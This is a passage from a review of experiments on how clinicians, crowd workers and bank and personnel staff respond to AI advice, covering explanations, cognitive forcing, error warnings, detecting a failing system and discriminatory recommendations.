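A larger experiment on brain scans did include wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and markings on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil,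 2026) summarises what appears to be the final version of the paper, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The advice was wrong for 20% of the scans.

Gaube and colleagues found that markings reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports that when marked advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At those odds, someone who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. However, the figure combines the effects of the markings and the prediction and leaves out scans with wrong advice, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.9 or 2.8 points in the melanoma experiments.

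The researchers also concluded that rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. This may be partly because each participant saw 40 correct predictions and only ten wrong ones. Someone who rejected 10% of the correct predictions and followed 40% of the wrong ones would make four mistakes of each kind, even though they were four times as likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong. The finding still matters for patients, because rejecting a correct warning of a bleed can leave it untreated.

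### A large gain in a small study

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight sleep professionals. Each marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in about twelve hours of overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. They did some of the marking alone, some with the AI's marks, and some with a "transparent" version that also showed the AI's confidence, its threshold for marking an arousal and the signals that had influenced it most.

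The researchers also varied when the professionals saw the AI's marks. In some sessions they saw them from the start. In others they finished their own marking first and then used the AI to check it, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In these sessions, the transparent version improved their identification of individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with the plain version.

The task may suit explanations unusually well. Kraft and colleagues had set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so the professionals had plenty of wrong marks to remove. The recording also contained the evidence they needed to judge each mark. They could use low confidence figures to find the marks most in need of checking, and the highlighted signals to see which parts of the recording to examine.

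But the transparent version combined several kinds of information, and the confidence figures alone might have produced the gain. There is also no test like a biopsy to settle whether an arousal occurred, and experts often disagree. Kraft and colleagues measured performance partly against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so anything that brought people closer to the AI would tend to look like an improvement. To address this, they also compared the results with a consensus of several people's marks.

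The more accurate arrangement took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start. They liked the transparency, and seven of the eight said they would use the system with few or no changes. A sleep clinic would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the extra time.

### Prescribing when nobody knows the right dose

Treatment decisions are harder to study than diagnoses because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may need intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but doctors vary widely in how much they give.

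In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each reviewed 16 cases drawn from a set of 24 patients. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's details alone or with the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses and a list of the inputs that had mattered most. The AI was trained on the records of about 17,000 patients.

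Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without it prescribed for the same patients. When the list of inputs was added, the difference was 85. For vasopressors, the difference was the same with and without the list. The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, but adding explanations didn't increase the suggestions' influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so they probably didn't study the lists for long.

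These differences overstate the AI's influence. They count changes in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors would produce some difference even if everyone ignored the advice. Doctors who saw their colleagues' doses differed from the unadvised group by 70 millilitres an hour, which was not statistically significant. The measure also doesn't show whether patients would have been better off. If the suggested dose was wrong, an explanation did no harm by failing to make it more persuasive.

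Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor's prescriptions had matched the explained suggestions, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that such ratings are a valid measure of an explanation's effect. This evidence is indirect, since a doctor could have matched the AI's dose for independent reasons, but it agrees with the finding that fraud analysts' opinions of explanations did not predict better decisions.

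Several doctors said that the listed inputs didn't make physiological sense. An AI is most valuable when it finds a pattern that doctors haven't noticed, but doctors may reject an explanation that describes an unfamiliar pattern. If designers show only familiar reasons, the explanation may convince doctors without telling them anything new.

The researchers tested only a simple list of inputs, which did not show how certain the AI was. They also cite an experiment on a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. The result is similar to that of Jabbour and colleagues, although this experiment was about treatment decisions.

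### Novices and specialists

The experiments differ on who benefits most from explanations. In the X-ray study, markings seemed to help non-radiologists more. On the brain scans, novices in particular found them more useful than plain predictions. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, by contrast, the clinicians most involved in examining skin lesions gained from explanations. Those who rarely examined lesions were the most accurate group with plain AI advice and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), and there was none in the 2025 experiment, though it measured experience by years in the profession rather than by how often people examined lesions.

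One possible reason is that the explanations demand different kinds of knowledge. A marking on an X-ray points a non-specialist to a spot that a radiologist would probably have checked anyway. A statement that a mole has "pseudopods", which are small finger-like projections at its edge, helps only someone who can recognise them and knows how much weight to give them. Someone who can't might ignore the statement or defer to it. No experiment here has tested this by giving both kinds of explanation to the same novices and specialists.

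### AI alerts in working hospitals

All of these experiments used recorded or written cases, which leave out much of what affects doctors at work. For example, half the images in the 2025 melanoma experiment showed cancer, whereas most patients whose scans an AI checks don't have the disease it looks for. Suppose 5% of head scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In every 1,000 scans, radiologists would see 45 correct alerts and about 48 false ones, even though the tool classified about 95% of scans correctly.

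Studies of working radiologists suggest that these problems occur in practice. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, surveyed users of a brain-bleed alert tool in a national network that reads scans remotely. The radiologists reported many false alarms and trusted the tool only under certain conditions. They also complained that alerts arrived late or inconsistently, and some worried about their legal position. A minority said the tool had made them less vigilant. One proposed improvement was to show more precisely where the tool suspected a bleed, so that radiologists could check it in seconds.

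A better explanation can't make advice useful if the advice adds nothing. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head scans from 2021 at a single medical centre, in which AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or shorten their reporting time. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that radiologists working alone outperformed the AI in what appears to be the same study. Newer models may help more, but the result shows why a hospital should check whether the advice helps its own staff before paying for explanations of it.

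*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in an emergency department where doctors used an accurate AI less and less as their shifts went on. Tired doctors would probably also open fewer explanations late in a shift if each one took an extra click.

None of these hospital studies compares the same alert with and without an explanation, so they can't show how explaining a sepsis warning would affect treatment on a busy ward. A hospital could test this by showing explanations for a random half of its alerts, then comparing how quickly staff treated patients who had sepsis and how often they treated patients who didn't. It would have to measure both, because a persuasive explanation could speed up necessary treatment while also increasing unnecessary treatment.

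Clinicians may want a different kind of information. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output and how it fitted into their work. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used AI.

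## Warnings and forced first judgments as guards against medical AI errors

Explanations did little to help doctors reject wrong advice, so a hospital might try simpler safeguards, such as warning doctors that the AI makes mistakes, telling them how reliable it is, or having them record their own judgment before they see its suggestion. Each has helped in some experiments, but none has reliably stopped people from following an AI when it is wrong.

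### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

A mammography experiment shows how large the problem can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

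| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine, and still followed many of the wrong suggestions. But because all the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 65% unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The AI was also wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

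Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. There seem to have been only three readers at each level, so this is weak evidence that experience protects readers.

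An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined cancers that the AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help. But accountability can also have the opposite effect. The Allegheny screeners sometimes followed a score against their own judgment because managers reviewed their overrides.

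### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors used cognitive forcing long before they had AI, through checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They reasoned that checking every recommendation takes effort, so people form a general opinion of the AI and then follow it or ignore it. People might not read an explanation closely, and it might only improve their opinion of the AI. An interruption at the moment of decision might get them to examine the case itself.

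In the experiment, 199 American crowd workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got the same help under one of three forcing procedures: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

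| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, compared with 67% under forcing. That loss was smaller than the gain on the other meals, but it applied to three times as many meals.

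People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it led participants who enjoy demanding mental work to choose both the right ingredient and the right replacement significantly more often. For those who enjoy it less, the improvement could have been due to chance, although both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

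The experiment compared forcing with ordinary explained advice, so it can't show whether forcing would work as well without an explanation. The three procedures also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that judging first works best.

Making a first judgment protects people from an AI's errors only if they keep that judgment when it is right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with an AI's output. When they changed a mammogram's category, they sometimes said the AI's output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI, and they may have felt reassured without looking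 at the image again.

### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

The most direct medical test of forced first judgments is an experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They recruited 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still in specialist training and 11 were more experienced.

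Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked while watching two kinds of graph of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first block of ten recordings, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

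Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others classified each recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone rated their confidence after each classification and their trust in the AI after every fifth recording.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first, although the researchers had predicted that judging first would help. The change in accuracy over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = .037), but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (p of about .09). There is therefore no sign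 that judging first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

The first judgments also measure how accurate people were without the AI. This unaided accuracy stayed roughly level across the four blocks, and from the second block onward participants were less accurate with the AI. In the last block, the people who judged first must have changed many right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

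Participants also became less sure of their first judgments, although those judgments were no less accurate. Their confidence had clearly fallen by the third block, while their trust in the AI didn't clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, but when asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

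It is unclear how far these results apply to a hospital. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the mismatched graphs may have confused people as much as the wrong recommendations did. Participants also had no patient in front of them and almost none of the other information a doctor would use. The study found no effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed one. On the other hand, participants did not face the tiredness and time pressure that make mistakes harder to catch at work.

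### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone or, alternatively, if they do no worse than the person would unaided.

Participants never clearly outperformed both the AI alone and people working without it. In the first block, they scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people had done without it.

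Each standard is easy to meet in some circumstances without any real oversight. Someone who tossed a coin in the last block would have scored about 50% and easily beaten an AI that was always wrong. A doctor who is right 80% of the time unaided can meet the do-no-worse standard by copying a 90% accurate AI without listening to any heartbeats. A hospital therefore needs to check both standards. Improving on the AI is harder while it works well, and matching the doctors' unaided accuracy is harder once it fails.

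### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a short message could make people more careful. In three experiments, participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. People make very few mistakes on this task on their own. A simulated AI gave recommendations for the first 60 samples. Ten of these were wrong, always for the same kind of sample, one with a 60 to 40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

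The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second experiment recruited 198 people online and replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

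| Experiment | Group | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment the "with the AI" column covers the same 60 samples for everyone, including the group that worked alone.

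Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise an AI's error rate more than its accuracy. Their results point in that direction, but the difference between the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group significantly outperformed only the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

The general warning worked well in the second experiment, but in the third, a planned repeat, it had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned participants made mistakes on 32% of the samples in question, eight times the rate of people working alone. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit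 is suggestive at best.

Unlike the heart-sound participants, most people in these experiments knew that the AI was making mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in both groups with AI help said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first, the people who got no figure made the most accurate estimate but copied the most errors. Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't seem to be enough for people to identify which recommendations to reject, even when the evidence is on the screen.

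Stronger warnings might work better, but they could also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

People might work out for themselves that a system is wrong if they see what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this with 223 people who described themselves as physicians. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. Participants chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

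The labels were meaningless. In one experiment the drug helped both kinds of patient equally, and in the other it helped nobody. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
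| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, a typical physician treated about 27 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 others. In the first group 19 recovered, and in the second 12 did. The recovery rates were almost identical, but the average ratings differed by more than 18 points. With the useless drug, the physicians were wrong about the labels and believed that the drug worked.

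Following the labels at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons can't fully explain why the final ratings differed, since by then the physicians had seen all 60 results. But the experiment was simpler than medical practice, where patients come with histories and test results, and doctors have more choices than whether to give a single drug.

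The experiments didn't test any safeguard, but they suggest that a forced first judgment would have helped little, because the physicians had nothing to base one on. They might have done better with a running count of how many treated and untreated patients had recovered under each label.

### How the AI did on similar cases

General warnings and overall accuracy figures don't show people which recommendations are doubtful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested more specific information with 272 American crowd workers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, which is not a medical task. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases that counted, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

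To find out where the AI tended to go wrong, the researchers trained a second model on its mistakes. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. For each case, some participants could see how often the AI had been right about similar people, along with its overall accuracy of 80%.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
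| Prediction, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw similar cases did 2.5 points better, and those who also saw confidence scores did 3.5 points better. A rough calculation suggests that the first difference could easily be due to chance and that the second is on the borderline of statistical significance.

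The gains came mostly from people following the AI more often when it was right. The odds of accepting a correct prediction were about twice as high with either kind of information as with the prediction alone. Compliance with wrong predictions didn't change significantly overall, because it fell for some errors and rose for others. The researchers had picked the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with appropriately low figures and half with misleadingly high ones. Similar-case figures cut the odds of following an error with a low figure by 45%, but raised the odds of following one with a high figure by almost 90%. Confidence scores had the same pattern, with an even larger rise for errors with high figures.

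An earlier study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), found something similar when participants read descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI tended to fail. In one task, they had trusted the AI's wrong answers about two types of woodpecker, and the description brought their accuracy back to what it was without AI. But in at least one task, most of the overall improvement came from participants relying more on the AI in cases the descriptions didn't cover.

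*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which shares four authors with the income study, applies that study's results to physicians. It claims that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, because people shown that information followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed them somewhat less often than people shown confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. Whether accuracy on similar cases would help doctors remains untested, as does the effect of the immediate feedback that participants received, which few doctors get.

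### Catching an error and noticing a failing system

To catch a wrong recommendation, a doctor needs evidence about the patient it concerns. Noticing that a system has begun to fail takes evidence from many patients, and one doctor may never see enough of them. Accuracy figures for similar past cases can help with weaknesses that developers already know about, but they would still be reassuringly high if a software update had broken the system last week.

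A simple calculation shows why the decline in the heart-sound experiment was hard to spot. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on about 26 of every 100 cases if the AI is right 90% of the time, and on 44 if it is right 60% of the time. In ten cases, that is a rise from about three disagreements to four, but a doctor would see four or more about a quarter of the time even with the AI working normally. A hospital that counted disagreements over 1,000 cases would see a rise from about 260 to 440, which is far too large to be chance.

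Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it, and its users did not realise how badly it was failing. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures, and Sánchez proposes studying how often users override a system as a warning sign.

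Override rates would understate the problem if doctors gave way to the AI, as many did in the heart-sound experiment. If doctors dropped half of their disagreements after seeing the AI's answer, the hospital would count a rise from 130 to 220 overrides instead. Forced first judgments avoid this problem because doctors record them before seeing the AI's answer. They might therefore be more useful for monitoring the AI than for protecting each decision, and a hospital could collect them for a random sample of cases to limit the extra work. More disagreement could also mean that the patients had changed or that the doctors had got worse, so someone would still have to check a sample against confirmed diagnoses. None of these experiments tested this kind of monitoring.

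## Bank and personnel staff asked to catch discrimination

Discrimination is harder to spot in a single case than a bad medical recommendation, because refusing one applicant may look reasonable even if it is part of a pattern of refusing women or foreigners. EU law nonetheless relies on the people who oversee AI systems to limit such risks. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany would do so. They followed a biased system as often as a fair one, though they followed neither very often.

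### A fair model and a biased one

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) needed applicants whose performance they already knew, so they recruited 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, which stood in for a job, people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

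The researchers then trained two models for each task. The "generic" model used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, because reweighting the training data to offset the bias hadn't protected both characteristics at once. Its outputs could still differ between men and women if, for example, women in the sample had lower incomes.

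Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic model. Those with advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The characteristic grades were calculated with LIME, one of the feature-attribution methods the fraud analysts had used. With the generic model, the screen could show a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female".

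The experiment tests whether people resist advice that they know to be discriminatory, not whether they can discover the bias themselves. The researchers told one group that its model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that its model avoided this. Everyone who had advice also saw the reasons for it, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added.

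### What happened to women and Italians

Most pairs of applicants differed in gender or nationality but not both. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chances when the others on the screen stayed the same. By this measure, people do not discriminate by gender if they choose a woman over a man with an otherwise equal profile about half the time.

| | Gender | Nationality |
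|---|---|---|
| No AI | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
| Fair model | The preference for women disappeared | German participants still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | The preference for women disappeared and may have reversed | The preference for Germans grew |

It is unclear whether the generic model produced discrimination against women overall. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues say that it did in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment. According to the detailed results in the full report, both models reduced discrimination against men, with a reversal reported only among male participants. The effect on nationality discrimination is clearer. It was larger among Italian participants, who hadn't favoured either nationality when working alone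 but discriminated against Italian applicants when given the generic model's advice.

### Whether they followed the advice or ignored it

The Centre has described the main result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says they were "just as likely to follow" advice from a fair system as from an unfair one.

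The full report shows that both are true. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The AI's influence remained after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics, so it was probably real, but it was small with both models.

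People who barely respond to any advice can't respond much less to biased advice. So the experiment doesn't show how staff would treat a biased system they relied on heavily, which is when an employer most needs them to notice the bias.

The 2024 summary adds that people ignored the advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences". Participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those who preferred Italians, for example, chose more Italians. But the link between preference and choice was about as strong among people who had no AI, so the advice seems not to have changed their preferences.

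The researchers had also worried that fair advice could make discrimination more precise. Suppose an employer hires a woman only if she is at least two points better than the best man, and the true scores are 7 for her and 6 for him. With accurate AI advice, the employer sees that the gap is one point and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, but the advice had so little influence that it could hardly have produced it.

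### Good advice that people left unused

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Participants would have earned more by following the advice. They earned no more from their own choices than they would have from random picks, with or without AI.

| Average result of the chosen applicant | What participants achieved | If they had always followed the AI |
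|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic model | 110 points repaid | 120 |
| Lending, fair model | 107 points repaid | 115 |
| Hiring, generic model | 60 correct sums | 65 |
| Hiring, fair model | 60 correct sums | 61 |

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people and kept no separate group for a final test, so the models may have predicted these applicants better than they would predict new ones. The money at stake was also small. Always following the generic model would have earned a participant about 43 cents more in lending and 84 cents more in hiring.

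The table also shows that the biased models gave the more profitable advice, so a participant's wish to earn more conflicted with any wish to avoid discrimination. A lender may face the same conflict.

In questionnaires, participants rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. How much participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they followed it. A bank that asked its staff whether they were watching for bias could therefore get reassuring answers unrelated to their decisions.

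### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them, all working in Italy, later joined group workshops. In these conversations, people said they represented their employer's point of view and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. The experiment couldn't test this, because the participants were choosing for themselves. An employee who is allowed to override a biased recommendation may still decide not to, because it seems to be what the company wants.

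The professionals also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They were happy to let AI process data but doubted it could judge something like an interview, which was one of the things it graded in the experiment. Thirteen volunteers are too few to explain the behaviour of 1,411 people, but their doubts suggest one reason the advice had so little effect.

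The Centre also held workshops with specialists in fair AI and with policymakers. Both groups wanted organisations to check the results of decisions people make with AI, not just compliance with the rules. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend reviewing overrides for bias, since an override can introduce discrimination as well as correct it.

### When the screen highlights "she"

In another experiment, people had to work out for themselves whether a model was biased. For *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 crowd workers to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software for similar tasks when they search for candidates online. Every participant saw the same AI recommendations, and the researchers chose the biographies so that all the AI's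 mistakes fitted a stereotype.

| Person in the biography | AI said "teacher" | AI said "professor" |
|---|---|---|
| Women teachers | 3 | 0 |
| Women professors | 3 (wrong) | 1 |
| Men teachers | 1 | 3 (wrong) |
| Men professors | 0 | 3 |

One group saw only the recommendations. The second saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research" or "students". The third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that used separate vocabularies and agreed on all 14 biographies.

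The groups were right 59.5%, 56.9% and 58.0% of the time, respectively, and the differences could be due to chance. But *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people who saw gendered highlights overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones.

The table above shows why the extra overrides didn't help. A reader who sees "she" highlighted learns something about how the model made its prediction, but nothing about the woman's job. Six women are labelled "teacher", and three of those labels are right. If a reader starts to distrust these labels and overrides one more right one and one more wrong one, they make one mistake and correct another. The split is even because of which biographies the researchers chose. If nine in ten of the labels were right, overriding them out of the same suspicion would add many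 more mistakes than it corrected.

The highlights did change who was misjudged. Without highlights, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men professors. Gendered highlights narrowed this gap from about 19 points to about 10, because people misjudged fewer women and more men. Job-related highlights widened the gap. An employer who looked only at the gap would conclude that gendered highlights had helped people catch biased mistakes, when they had only shifted some of the mistakes from women to men.

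People also judged the model's fairness by which words were highlighted, rating it 2.5 out of 5 on average when the words were gendered and 3.5 when they were job-related. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest. But the ratio of useful overrides to harmful ones was the same at every fairness rating, so people who distrusted the model were no better at choosing which recommendations to override.

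The participants weren't recruiters, and each saw only one kind of highlight. A system in real use might highlight "she" in one biography and "research" in the next, which could make the gendered words either more or less noticeable.

### Why hiding the word leaves the bias in place

The model with job-related highlights looked fairer but made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes on these biographies. The researchers had picked cases where the two models agreed, so this doesn't prove that they were equally biased in general. Still, a model can make biased errors even when its explanations highlight job-related words.

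Bias can persist without any openly gendered words because other words can also indicate gender. In the researchers' data, "dance", "art" and "engineering" were among the words that predicted a person's gender. Suppose, hypothetically, that women professors mention their students more often than men professors do. A model that has learned to associate "students" with teachers will then misclassify more of the women as teachers, and the highlighted word will look relevant.

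*Social Norm Bias* (2021) found that words like "mother", "romance" and "daughter" could still influence models that predict occupations such as surgeon and nurse, even when the models were built with standard fairness corrections. The Joint Research Centre's "fair" models may have the same weakness, since the researchers made them fair by removing two inputs.

Removing a word from the explanation is an even weaker step, because the model may still use that word. A model that uses gender also isn't always less fair. Schoeffer and colleagues point to real cases in which including information about gender or race made women or Black people better off. Whether an explanation highlights "she" is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the model discriminates.

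### Telling people how biased a prediction is

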